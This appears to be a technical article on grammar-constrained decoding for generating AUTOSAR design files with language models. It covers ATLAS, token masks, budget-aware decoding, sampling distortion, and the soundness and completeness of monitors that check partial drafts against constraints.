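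ATLAS either runs a pushdown automaton directly or unfolds it to a fixed depth d, turning every possible stack of up to d entries into an ordinary state. Unfolding makes masks and logs uniform, but the number of states can become very large. If three kinds of element could contain one another freely, the 14 levels found in ATLAS's test files would allow 7,174,453 stacks. Real schemas permit far fewer, but the number still grows fast enough to keep d modest. The unfolded version cannot generate an artifact nested more deeply than d, even if the artifact conforms to the schema. Ma and colleagues recommend a shallower bound as one way to keep the output varied. It is unclear why this would help, since lowering d can only remove possible outputs.

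Automata can also grow for reasons other than nesting. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function with parameters x1 to xn and y1 to yn, where at least one pair must be complete. A deterministic automaton is always in a single state, which must record which of the x values have appeared, so each extra pair doubles the number of combinations. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several possibilities at once, so its size grows only in proportion to n. For the SQL grammar in their experiments, the nondeterministic automaton had 7,999 states when it read single characters, and the deterministic one had 57,263. At the token level, the nondeterministic automaton had 31,858 states, while building the deterministic one ran out of memory.

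### Tokens do not line up with grammar symbols

The R1 automaton above simplifies the problem by treating a whole tag as one token. A real grammar works with *terminals*, such as a number, a bracket or the word "true", and a language model's tokens need not match them. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) explains that one token may contain a complete terminal ("true"), part of one ("tru") or several ("}]").

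Their worked example is a grammar for sums with parentheses. After the prefix "1", the token "+" completes a number and starts an operator. The checker should allow this token because "1+2" is a valid sum. The token ")" also completes the number, but the checker should block it because there is no open parenthesis to close. After the prefix "(1", the checker should allow ")". The checker therefore has to work out which terminals a token would complete, which one could come next, and whether the parser's stack accepts that sequence.

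Trying this from scratch for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary would take seconds per step. Decoders therefore do much of the computation in advance. GreatGramma, the decoder introduced in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), prepares a table of the terminal sequences that each token can produce, then checks only those sequences against the parser during generation. According to the paper, older decoders take too long to prepare when the grammar changes often. ATLAS can assemble a different schema for each component, so a decoder would have to repeat this preparation for each new schema.

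Constrained decoders are easy to get wrong. Bhat and colleagues used Lean to prove that a corrected GreatGramma checker allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid output. In the process they found a bug in the published design. For a pattern that accepts any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a", the decoder could stop after "ab", which is incomplete. Earlier tests had found that some other decoders blocked valid tokens or never finished their preparation. One decoder, XGrammar, failed to compile one test grammar and looped or crashed on others.

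The proof assumes that every character is also a token and that the language has a whitespace character that can separate any two terminals without changing the meaning. Python and YAML may fail the whitespace condition because their indentation matters. Ma and colleagues support their own guarantee with a short proof sketch about the automaton, which would not rule out the kind of programming error that Bhat and colleagues found.

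### Running out of tokens

Every deployed model has an output length limit, and a prefix that can be completed in principle may need more tokens than remain. In the R1 automaton, the model can add words to the description indefinitely without breaking a rule. If it reaches the limit in the middle of the description, the file is invalid even though the mask worked correctly at every step.

The remedy is to count. Let need(s) be the last column of the table, the fewest tokens that lead from state s to an accepting state. With r tokens left, the software allows a token y only if:

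1 + need(δ(s, y)) ≤ r

Suppose four tokens remain and the model is writing the description. One more word leaves three, just enough to end the description, give the interface and close the port, so the mask blocks further words at the next step. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that such a mask is the least restrictive one that guarantees a valid output within the limit. On that paper's schemas, the mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens. The software can also report before generation starts that no valid output would fit.

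Dang and colleagues call the budget-aware version *globally constrained decoding*. They work backwards from the accepting states to find which states can still reach one in the remaining steps, and run this calculation as matrix operations on a graphics processor. They tested the method on function calls of up to 128 tokens written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. About 95% of the JSON outputs satisfied the constraint with ordinary masking, and all of them did with the budget-aware mask. Generation took 1.69 milliseconds per token without a mask, 1.83 with the ordinary one and 1.86 with the budget-aware one.

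Their method needs a finite automaton. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, extend the idea to pushdown automata by computing distances for stacks up to a chosen height. They assign each terminal the number of tokens it takes to write, discard any continuation whose distance to a valid ending exceeds the number of tokens left, and favour tokens that bring the output closer to an ending. If a valid ending can be reached from the start within the token limit, the decoder always returns a valid output. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a decoder that always stores one complete, checked ending and departs from it only when the new token also has a complete, checked ending.

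ATLAS deals with the limit afterwards. If generation stops early, a program appends the shortest sequence that reaches an accepting state. The result is structurally valid, but the program may have to invent content. If the cut comes just after PedalIn's name, the shortest ending includes an interface reference, and the program would choose whichever interface has the shortest path. (Ma and colleagues state that the shortest ending is unique. Two paths of equal length would tie, so the software also needs a fixed way to choose.)

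If the compiler is correct and there is a way to finish within the budget, masking guarantees that the completed output is structurally valid. It doesn't guarantee that PedalIn names the right interface, and R3 and R4 must still be handled in Layer 2.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can even make the wrong interface more likely. Suppose the prefix ends with "/Interfaces/" and the project has two interfaces, PedalPosition and BrakeForce. The model gives "Pedal" a probability of 0.1 and "Brake" 0.9, mostly from continuations to BrakePedalPosition, a plausible name that does not exist. It always completes "Pedal" to PedalPosition, but completes "Brake" to the valid name BrakeForce with a probability of only 0.01.

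Both first tokens can lead to a valid name, so the mask allows both and the software picks "Brake" 90% of the time. The mask then blocks every continuation except "Force". What one would want instead is the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact formula. Let h be the probability that the model, left to itself, would turn a prefix into a valid output. Conditional on validity, the probability of the next token v after the prefix x is:

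p(v | x, valid) = p(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x)

Here h(x) is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, so "Brake" should have a probability of 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. Ordinary masking ignores the size of h and checks only whether some valid ending exists. The outcomes differ widely:

| | A name that does not exist | BrakeForce | PedalPosition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 89.1% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Mask | 0% | 90% | 10% |
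| Conditioning on validity | 0% | 8.3% | 91.7% |

If both are sender-receiver interfaces, R2 also accepts BrakeForce, because it exists and its kind fits the port. The mask has replaced an error that any reference check would report with one that R2 can't detect.

The distortion can grow quickly with length. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers strings of five zeros and ones in which a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so a model with no preference among them should write 00000 once in 17 attempts, but under a mask it does so half the time. With 21 digits, it should write all zeros about once in a million attempts, but under a mask it would still do so half the time.

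Ma and colleagues expect the distortion to favour short artifacts, because a model under a mask may skip optional fields or close a list early. To counter this, ATLAS blocks the end of the output until the draft contains a minimum number of elements, and adds detail in a later pass. The minimum count helps with missing elements but does not prevent a wrong choice between two valid names.

### Correcting the distortion

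The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the software generates without a mask and discards invalid outputs until one passes. The accepted outputs follow the conditional distribution exactly. In the example this takes about nine attempts on average, but for a long file with many rules it could take millions.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the problem and proposed ASAp, an algorithm that learns from failed attempts. As *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains, the sampler records each invalid output it generates and subtracts that output's probability from the choices that led to it. If BrakePedalPosition accounts for all of the invalid 89.1%, one failure is enough to correct the probabilities. Subtracting 0.891 from the 0.9 for "Brake" leaves 0.009 against 0.1 for "Pedal", which is the correct ratio. If the model instead spreads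 its errors over thousands of names, the sampler must find them one by one and is little better than rejection sampling.

In tests on code and structured text, Park and colleagues found that ASAp's outputs still obeyed the grammar, and the model often assigned them higher probability than outputs from ordinary masking. Ma and colleagues rejected ASAp for ATLAS partly because safety-critical work needs deterministic rather than probabilistic guarantees. That objection seems mistaken, since ASAp also enforces the grammar. Their objection to its overhead on large and deeply nested files is stronger.

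Globally constrained decoding alone does not remove the distortion, because its mask is also a yes-or-no test. If both names fit within the budget, "Brake" still gets 90%. Dang and colleagues therefore combine it with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which writes several drafts in parallel and gives each a weight. A draft's weight shrinks when the mask forces the model into something improbable. The software regularly copies high-weight drafts and drops low-weight ones.

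Of ten drafts, nine might start with "Brake" and one with "Pedal". When the mask forces the next token after "Brake" to be "Force", the weight of each of the nine drops to 0.01, while the draft with PedalPosition keeps a weight of 1. The PedalPosition draft then holds 1 / 1.09, or 92%, of the total weight, which is the correct share. With only four drafts, there is a 66% chance that none starts with "Pedal", and reweighting can't recover a name that no draft contains.

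To steer drafts earlier, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. It is simple enough for the software to compute how likely a valid ending is under it, which gives an estimate of h. They tested the methods on 500 questions that the language model had to turn into database queries, and measured how often the query returned the right result:

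| Drafts | Ordinary mask | Budget-aware mask | Budget-aware mask with estimate of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from generating more drafts, and a two-point difference on 500 questions may be chance. Estimating h also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unmasked generation in the function-calling test, depending on the size of the simpler model.

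*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs. The model can then learn to avoid beginnings that the mask would force into a bad ending. The user must be able to retrain the model, so this doesn't help a company that rents one through a provider's service.

All of these methods except *GrammarRL* are designed to preserve the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. If the model wrongly gives BrakeForce the highest probability as the interface for a pedal, conditioning on validity will preserve that mistake.

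### When constraints help or harm answers

Several studies had reported that models answer less accurately under constrained decoding. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask is rarely to blame. Let Y be the correct answer and Z_t the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step t on the way to it. If the constraint permits Y, masking gives it the probability:

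P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

No Z_t is greater than 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt, the reasoning before the answer and the required format stay the same.

The result is compatible with the distortion above because the measure counts all wrong answers alike. In the interface example, PedalPosition has a probability of 10% with or without the mask, so by this measure the mask does no harm. But the mask replaces names that would fail a reference check with valid references to the wrong interface, which are much more dangerous for an engineer.

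Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition mathematics and a puzzle whose answer is the last letters of several names. They distinguished three kinds of constraint. *Format constraints* enforce a structure such as JSON, *validity constraints* also limit the possible answers, and *reasoning constraints* determine part of the reasoning.

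Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains. Requiring an answer of exactly four letters for the puzzle with four names raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint restored the missing letter. Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score in competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

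Much of the harm in earlier studies seems to come from making the model reason inside a JSON field. On the four-name puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B was right 9.8% of the time when it reasoned inside masked JSON, and 65.2% when it reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final answer. Without a mask, its JSON answers were never right. Some larger models lost little accuracy inside JSON or did slightly better. For artifact generation, it is safer to let the model plan in ordinary text and turn the mask on when the file begins.

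A constraint can also be too narrow. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code block, and if the schema doesn't allow the wrapper, it blocks an output that users might consider correct. Masked outputs also did not always parse. On a version of the puzzle with eight names, masking raised the parse rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 82.4% to only 93.8%. Outputs cut off at the token limit would explain this. Nguyen and colleagues used JSON with just one or two fields and left complex formats to future work, so their results don't transfer directly to AUTOSAR files.

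### ATLAS's single-file experiment

Ma and colleagues tested masking on 60 AUTOSAR software components that each fit in a single file. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in four set-ups. The first used plain prompting. The second added retrieval, which finds the relevant parts of the meta-model and puts them in the prompt. The third and fourth combined retrieval with a mask. In the third, a grammar derived from the AUTOSAR specifications restricted the output. In the fourth, the model wrote JSON under a mask, and a conventional program converted it to ARXML. They ran each set-up with minimal, standard and full descriptions of the components.

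| Set-up | Files that passed the XSD check | Time, minimal | Time, standard | Time, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0% | 21.9 s | 29.4 s | 46.3 s |
| Retrieval | 100% | 17.5 s | 33.2 s | 85.6 s |
| Retrieval and grammar mask | 100% | 8.0 s | 59.9 s | 123.7 s |
| Retrieval and JSON mask | 100% | 3.8 s | 13.4 s | 31.6 s |

GPT-5, prompted without examples or a mask, passed 50% of the time. It dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

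Ma and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that masking is a prerequisite for reliable generation, because retrieval without a mask also reached 100%. Both masked set-ups included retrieval, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A correct mask still has an advantage because it excludes structural failures by design, whereas 60 passes in 60 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

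JSON was fastest mainly because its outputs were shorter. With full descriptions, it used 1,291 tokens, compared with 3,610 for retrieval alone, and both took about 24 milliseconds per token. The grammar mask took about 40 milliseconds per token. Ma and colleagues put the time added by masking at under one millisecond per step, which fits the JSON figures but not the grammar ones.

The short outputs may also be incomplete. With minimal descriptions, the grammar set-up produced 155 tokens and retrieval alone produced 743. The grammar output may be shorter because it is more compact, or because generation stopped early, a risk Ma and colleagues warn about. A sparse file can pass an XSD check as easily as a complete one, and the experiment measured no other aspect of correctness.

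*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that ATLAS lacks, but on a different task. Language models wrote code that calls online services, and a program turned each service's official description into a mask. On 395 synthetic tasks where the models wrote the whole call, retrieval alone raised the average share of correct calls by 113%, masking alone by 209% and both together by 332%. When the prompt already gave the address, masking raised correctness by 143%, while retrieval lowered it by 3% because models added optional parameters they had just read about.

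Masking also reduced illegal addresses, methods and arguments to zero. Combining masking with retrieval was less dependable than masking alone, and several models did worse with both than with neither. Masking therefore had a clear effect of its own on this task, where calls were scored against both a known correct answer and the service's description. To learn whether this holds for AUTOSAR, researchers would need to run a mask without retrieval and check the content of the files.

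## Why a valid beginning does not guarantee a valid whole

A mask such as the one for R1 gives a *prefix-level guarantee*, meaning that at least one continuation of what the model has written so far satisfies the rule. The guarantee covers only the rules in the automaton. A braking system design can follow the grammar throughout and still have a response time of 52 ms, because the grammar accepts any number as a latency. Testing before each token whether a valid ending remains could extend the guarantee to R2, R3 and R4, but how well this works depends on the rule.

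Let w be the prefix, v a possible continuation and C a constraint on finished artifacts. The prefix w is *completable* for C if:

there is a v such that C(wv) is true

Here wv means w followed by v. The continuation v may be empty, so a finished, valid file also counts as completable. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for programs, where C parses the text into a tree and then tests the tree.

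### Three questions about a prefix

Three questions about a partial draft can have different answers: whether it has already broken a rule beyond repair, whether a valid ending exists, and whether this particular model will write one. Suppose the model has written the sensor and the controller but not the actuator. C requires an actuator from the project's catalogue and a total time of at most 50 ms (R4), and the fastest actuator in the catalogue takes 5 ms.

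| Sensor and controller together | Is R4 already broken? | Does a valid ending exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 35 ms | No | Yes, with an actuator of up to 15 ms |
| 45 ms | No | Yes, but only with a 5 ms actuator |
| 48 ms | No | No, since 48 + 5 = 53 |
| 52 ms | Yes | No |

The 48 ms draft contains no error, so a checker that inspects only what the model has written would pass it. But every possible ending either exceeds 50 ms or uses an actuator that doesn't exist. A draft that has broken a rule beyond repair has no valid ending, but a draft can also have no valid ending before it breaks any rule. Chen, Babikian and Hernández López (2026), in *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation*, call both situations "unfixable" violations and note that facts that are harmless alone can cause one in combination.

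Whether a draft can be completed also depends on what C contains. If C omits the catalogue, the 48 ms draft can be completed, because a 2 ms actuator would satisfy R4. A monitoring program without the catalogue would therefore let the draft continue, which would be correct under the constraints it checks.

In the 45 ms draft, a valid ending exists, but the model may be unlikely to write it. If the model gives the figure 5 a probability of 2%, it will usually fail without help. Software could block every other number and force the 5, which is fine if the designer is free to choose the actuator. But if the car already has a 12 ms actuator, the forced figure is false, and the file passes R4 even though the real system takes 57 ms. C can't be used to tell a design choice from a fact about the hardware unless somebody has added that fact to C.

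A check on a number has to wait until the number ends, because a prefix that seems to break a rule may still become valid. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a sum that may contain only odd numbers and must have an even total. The prefix "1+2" seems to contain an even number, but the model may add more digits, and "1+221" is valid. Once the model writes another plus sign, the 2 is final and no valid ending remains. Similarly, a "4" in a latency may be the start of "48".

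A model can also fail by never finishing, for instance by opening brace after brace, as Dang and colleagues point out. Suppose a model writing nested lists opens another list with probability 0.6 at each step and closes one with probability 0.4. After the first opening bracket, the chance that it ever closes every list is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. In the remaining third of cases it goes on forever, even though every prefix it writes could be completed. The budget-aware masks described earlier prevent this.

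### The two errors a monitor can make

A *monitor* is a program that reads a prefix and either accepts or rejects it. Nagy and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if every prefix it accepts is completable, and *complete* if it accepts every completable prefix.

| | A valid ending exists | No valid ending exists |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | Correct | Unsound: the draft heads for a dead end |
| Monitor rejects | Incomplete: a valid artifact is lost | Correct |

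Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A monitor that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound.

With both properties, generation can't get stuck. A completable prefix either is already valid and may end, or has a next token that leads to another completable prefix. An unsound monitor lets the 48 ms draft continue. The software then finds that every actuator fails and has to go back and change the controller or the sensor, which may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

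The literature uses "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call a verifier sound if it rejects only drafts that have no valid ending. Nagy and colleagues call the same property complete. A verifier that is sound in Chen's sense may accept the 48 ms draft, so a reader who sees "under a sound verifier" in a safety argument needs to check which of the two errors the verifier avoids.

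The algorithm that Nagy and colleagues describe tests C again on the finished text and returns the text only if it passes. If that final test is correct, every text it returns satisfies C, even when the monitor is unsound. A monitor saves work by stopping bad drafts early, but an incomplete one may reject good designs. The final test therefore matters much more to an assessor than the monitor does.

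For grammars, a monitor can be both sound and complete, as Bhat and colleagues proved in Lean. To prove completeness, they take any valid text and show, token by token, that the mask never blocks it. Soundness was harder to prove because they had to show that every allowed prefix can be completed into a valid text. This requires a further sequence of grammar symbols that the parser could accept, and actual characters that produce those symbols in that order.

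### Why exact answers can be out of reach

Checking a finished artifact is often far easier than deciding whether a valid one exists. Suppose a file begins with the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 and must continue with three whole numbers that solve it. Checking an answer takes an instant, but finding the first known solution, in 2019, took more than a million hours of computing time. Its numbers have 17 digits. Until then, nobody knew whether the file could be validly completed. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether a whole-number solution exists. An exact monitor for files that begin with such equations is therefore impossible, even though a validator for them needs only arithmetic.

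The same problem arises with ordinary programs. Nagy and colleagues point out that it is undecidable in general whether a partial program can be completed to satisfy a constraint, even when a checker can decide whether any given finished program satisfies it. One of their applications makes a language model write only well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript, and no monitor for that task can be both sound and complete. Theirs is complete, so it never blocks a partial program that could still become well typed, but it may accept some that can't.

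If the length of the output is limited, a beginning has only finitely many possible endings. Whether any of them gives a valid whole is therefore decidable in principle, provided that the final check always gives an answer. But there can be far too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 tokens left, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings.

Some engineering rules are hard to satisfy even when few choices remain. Suppose a car has two control units with 10 MB of memory each, and four programs need 4, 4, 6 and 6 MB. Putting one small and one large program on each unit works. If a draft puts both small programs on the first unit, it uses only 8 MB there and breaks no limit, but the two large programs no longer both fit. This is easy to see with four programs, but the general problem, which can involve hundreds of programs and many units, is NP-hard. No known method solves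 every case quickly, and one that did would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems. Checking a finished allocation only requires adding up the program sizes on each unit.

Completability is hard to decide in general, but solvers often answer particular cases quickly. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) turns completability into a solver query, which returns "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". It proves its method sound and complete for an ideal solver that never returns "unknown". When a real solver does, the software can reject the draft, which is safe but may lose a valid program, or it can continue and query the solver again when more text has settled the question. If it continues, it must not release the result until a later check succeeds.

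### Safety properties and finite files

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) addresses a similar problem in running programs by distinguishing two kinds of property. If a run violates a *safety property*, such as "the brakes never act unless the driver has pressed the pedal", the violation always shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can undo it. A *liveness property*, such as "the brakes eventually respond", can still come true after any finite number of steps. Every property of infinite runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

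Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) applied this to monitors that watch a program and stop it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce a requirement that the brakes eventually respond, because however long they have failed to respond, they might still do so at the next step, so the monitor never detects a violation.

In a weak sense, Layer 1 monitors can enforce every rule that a validator can check, so rules other than safety rules need not wait for Layer 2. The theory that limits monitors to safety rules concerns runs that may go on forever, but a file ends. If the end-of-output marker counts as a step, any broken rule can be detected by that step. A monitor can then run any validator and block the marker if the file fails.

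Blocking the end of an invalid file has limited use. A security monitor succeeds if it stops a program before a password leaks, but stopping a generator leaves the engineer without an artifact. In the 52 ms draft, a monitor that only blocks the end marker would make the model keep writing indefinitely, even though no continuation could make the file valid. The generator therefore needs an early check for completability, meaning whether the draft can still be extended into a valid file.

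The distinction still helps classify individual rules. A rule that forbids something ("at most", "no cycle") behaves like a safety property, because one wrong element can break it permanently. A rule that requires something ("at least two channels", "every reference has a target") behaves like a liveness property, because later text may still satisfy it. Under a token limit, however, that text must fit in the remaining tokens. If a draft still needs two interface definitions of at least 60 tokens each and only 100 tokens remain, it can no longer become valid, even though it has not yet broken any rule.

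### When each of the four rules fails for good

| Rule | What makes a violation final | What a monitor has to store |
|---|---|---|
| R1: one interface per port | The port closes without an interface, or names a second one | The state of the current port |
| R2: the interface exists and fits | The named interface turns out to have the wrong kind, or the last place to define it has passed | All references that still lack a target |
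| R3: no cycle | A connection closes a loop | All connections so far |
| R4: at most 50 ms | The latencies so far, plus the least that the rest can take, exceed 50 ms | A running total and a minimum for each missing component |

R1 is local, and the small automaton shown earlier decides it exactly.

When the model writes that PedalIn uses /Interfaces/PedalPosition, the interface may not exist yet, but a later definition can still satisfy R2. A monitor adds the path to a list, removes it when a suitable interface appears, and allows the output to end only when the list is empty. If the model defines PedalPosition as a client-server interface but the port expects a sender-receiver one, the violation is final, provided that no two interfaces may share a path. Without that rule, a second definition at the same path could still satisfy R2, because the OCL version given earlier requires only that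 some suitable interface exist.

The order of the file also matters. If the format puts all interfaces before all components, the language model can't add a missing interface once it has started on the components. Chen and colleagues test whether a partial model, meaning the set of facts established so far, can still grow into a valid one. That set has no file order, so another interface can always be added to it. Such a check can therefore accept a draft whose text can't be completed validly, unless it also takes the order into account.

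R3 is simple to check. Adding connections never removes a cycle, so once the model writes one, nothing it adds later can repair the draft. When a draft adds a connection from component A to component B, the monitor only has to search for an existing route from B back to A. For a few hundred components, this takes a tiny fraction of a second.

For R4, latencies are never negative, so the total along a path can only grow. A monitor can therefore reject a draft when the time used plus the least possible remainder exceeds 50 ms. This is the token budget calculation with milliseconds in place of tokens, and it catches the 48 ms draft before the model starts writing the actuator. The check depends on knowing that the path will include an actuator. If the file lists its connections last and the design might contain several separate paths, the monitor can't yet determine which latencies belong to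 the same path.

R4 is harder when component times are ranges. If the sensor takes 5 to 10 ms and the controller takes 20 to 30 ms, the monitor must search for an actuator that works for every combination of the two. In the worst case they take 40 ms together, which leaves 10 ms for the actuator. An actuator that takes 5 to 9 ms is therefore acceptable, but one that takes 8 to 12 ms is not, even though many combinations with it would stay under the limit.

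A draft may also have no completion that satisfies every rule, even when each rule could be satisfied separately. Suppose the design may contain only the three components, and another rule requires every port to have a connection. The actuator has an unused output and the controller an unused input. The draft can still satisfy R3 if both ports stay unconnected, or the connection rule if they are joined. But joining them closes a loop from the controller to the actuator and back, which violates R3, so no completion satisfies both rules. Running an exact monitor for each rule side by side therefore does not give an exact monitor for the whole set.

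### ATLAS's line between the layers

In their original account of ATLAS, Ma and colleagues divide the layers by how much of the artifact each check needs. The decoder can check structural rules on every prefix. They argue that semantic and logical validators need the complete artifact, because these have to build a table of all the names in the system, follow references between files, or solve constraints on time and numbers.

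Confirming a rule requires the complete artifact. A checker can't confirm R4 until it has read the last latency on the path, or R1 until it has read the last port in the file, which may lack an interface. Refuting a rule can take only part of the artifact. One port without an interface refutes R1, one loop refutes R3, and two latencies can be enough to refute R4. Constrained decoding works by ruling out bad continuations, so the need for a complete artifact to confirm a rule doesn't separate semantic rules from structural ones.

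The individual reasons do not amount to a general barrier either. Software can add names to a table as the model writes them, as a compiler does when it reads a program. References to files that already exist are available from the start. Chen and colleagues' system checks multiplicities, references and the absence of cycles while the model is still writing, which is direct evidence against a strict division.

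The early lines of a program can also break some rules about its behaviour at run time. Maghera and colleagues give a short C fragment that allocates memory for a number and then stores 16 divided by an input there. If the allocation fails, the program writes to an invalid address, and if the input is zero, it divides by zero. No later line can undo either fault.

ATLAS also assigns some rules to a layer according to their source. Rules that a language model extracts from prose go only to Layer 2, because they may need context from the whole artifact. Some do, but checking that "the period of a timing event must be greater than zero" requires only one number, whether the rule comes from a schema or a PDF. ATLAS is more flexible with lists of permitted values and simple numeric limits, which appear in both layers. Layer 1 enforces whatever it can decide from the prefix.

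The revised paper largely drops the strict separation between the layers. Ma and colleagues now assign each rule to a layer according to how the rule is expressed and what the available software can enforce, and they state that the layers aren't a fixed division between syntax and semantics. For example, Layer 1 offers only targets of the right type for a reference, and Layer 2 checks that the finished reference points to something that exists.

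Constraining tokens during generation and checking the finished file remain separate layers for practical reasons. Looking up a mask is quick, while a solver may take much longer or return no answer. Another team may still be writing the file that contains the interface, so the information doesn't exist yet. A hosted model may not allow custom checks between tokens. The constrained text may also differ from the delivered file. If the model writes JSON that a program then converts to ARXML, the mask guarantees valid JSON, but the order of the JSON fields doesn't fix the order of the ARXML elements. The conversion program has to order them correctly, so someone still has to check the ARXML.

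### What the ATLAS theorems establish

Ma and colleagues' *prefix safety* theorem formalizes the Layer 1 guarantee that every prefix can still reach an accepting state and that appending the shortest ending makes the artifact structurally valid. The proof assumes that the automaton expresses the rules correctly and that the compiler has removed all dead ends from it. The second condition is easy to overlook because the mask tests only whether a next state exists.

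The shortest ending can also cause problems in Layer 2. Suppose generation stops just after the controller in the 48 ms draft. The grammar requires an actuator with a latency and accepts any number. If the repair program inserts a 1, the total is 49 ms and R4 passes. If it inserts a 9, the total is 57 ms and R4 fails. The structural theorem holds in both cases, even though the latency is invented.

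In a further theorem, on evidence collected during generation, Ma and colleagues state that if a prefix is structurally safe, then any structurally valid completion has evidence that passes the structural check. The theorem adds little because it already assumes that the completion is valid. They present it as a step towards guarantees for the whole artifact, but although it covers the artifact's full length, it covers only some of its rules.

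Its proof sketch also treats several structural rules together on the grounds that their separate pieces of evidence can be combined. That is correct for finished artifacts, since a file that passes each check passes them all. It can fail for prefixes, as with the loop above. Suppose one rule allows at most four elements in a file and another requires a separate interface element for each port. A draft with three ports can still be completed to satisfy either rule alone, but satisfying both would take six elements. The argument works if ATLAS compiles all its structural rules into one automaton and then removes the dead ends, but not if separate automata track the rules.

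The theorem on compilation connects the written constraints with the validators, and it has two parts:

- If an artifact satisfies the rules, it passes.
- If an artifact passes, it satisfies the rules, provided that its nesting is no deeper than a bound d.

The first statement protects the engineer from false alarms. An assessor who sees a pass and wants to conclude that the rule holds needs the second statement, which, as stated, is the one with the limit.

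The limit seems to be in the wrong place for the unfolded automaton that ATLAS uses. Since that automaton excludes anything nested more deeply than d, a valid file with 14 levels would fail when d is 10, which contradicts the first statement. For the second, no limit would be necessary, because nothing deeper than d could pass. The theorem as written fits a different kind of checker, one that examines the first d levels and ignores the rest:

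| File, with d = 10 | Checker that rejects deeper files | Checker that ignores deeper levels |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, 14 levels | Rejected | Accepted |
| Error at level 12 | Rejected | Accepted |

Rejecting a valid file is a nuisance that an engineer will notice, but accepting an error at level 12 is dangerous and may go unnoticed. Nesting this deep is realistic, since the ATLAS test files reached 14 levels. A project could find out which kind of checker it has by submitting a file with a known error just deeper than the bound.

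The numeric checks also depend on whether the solver searches for a satisfying choice of values or for a violation. In the formal definition of ATLAS's evidence, the logic check passes if the solver finds the formulas satisfiable. This is the right test when the artifact fixes every number. When a number is missing or has a range, satisfiable means only that some choice of values works. In the solver example given earlier, all three latencies had ranges and the solver searched for a violation. If it had searched for a satisfying choice instead, it could have returned 5, 20 and 8 ms, a total of 33 ms, and R4 would have passed although the same design can take 52 ms. Such a pass would establish only completability, meaning that the design could meet the limit, but the assessor needs to know that it meets the limit for all allowed values.

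The revised paper makes a more modest claim for Layer 1. A correctly implemented decoder ensures that complete outputs comply with the constraints in its compiled grammar, within the features the decoder supports.

### Requirements outside the constraint

Every result above is relative to C. A controller that always sends a braking force of zero can satisfy R1 to R4, because none of them requires the car to brake. An exact monitor for all four rules would accept it at every token, and so would the final validator.

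Expert reviewers found faults of this kind in larger AUTOSAR systems that ATLAS generated. In one system, a component that monitors the health of the others was supposed to receive status reports from them. Instead, it read their ordinary working data to infer their health, although its ports and interfaces matched in type. The same system's secure communication chain lacked some of the steps for creating and verifying authentication tags, yet the system imported into a commercial AUTOSAR tool without difficulty.

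Ma and colleagues attribute such faults partly to invariants that the system's plan left implicit. The plan listed components and the interfaces between them, but it didn't state that health information must flow from the monitored components to the health monitor. An engineer could write this as a rule about the direction of certain connections, and a program checking the language model's output could then reject a wrong connection as soon as the model wrote it. Without such a rule, finding the fault depends on a reviewer who knows what the health monitor is for.

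## Checking meaning while the text is being generated

A grammar can't express rules about links between components, such as which data a health monitor must read. To enforce such a rule during generation, software has to keep track of the names, types, links and numbers in the draft and work out what the missing parts could still be. Researchers have done this with an automaton that carries types, a set of syntax trees, a single tree with holes, or a graph, and tested all four on programs rather than design models.

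### Types in an unfinished program

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) presents a method that enforces the typing rules of TypeScript, a programming language that distinguishes types of value such as numbers and strings. In the paper's tests, about 94% of the errors that stopped generated programs from compiling were type errors, and a grammar mask could have prevented only the other 6%.

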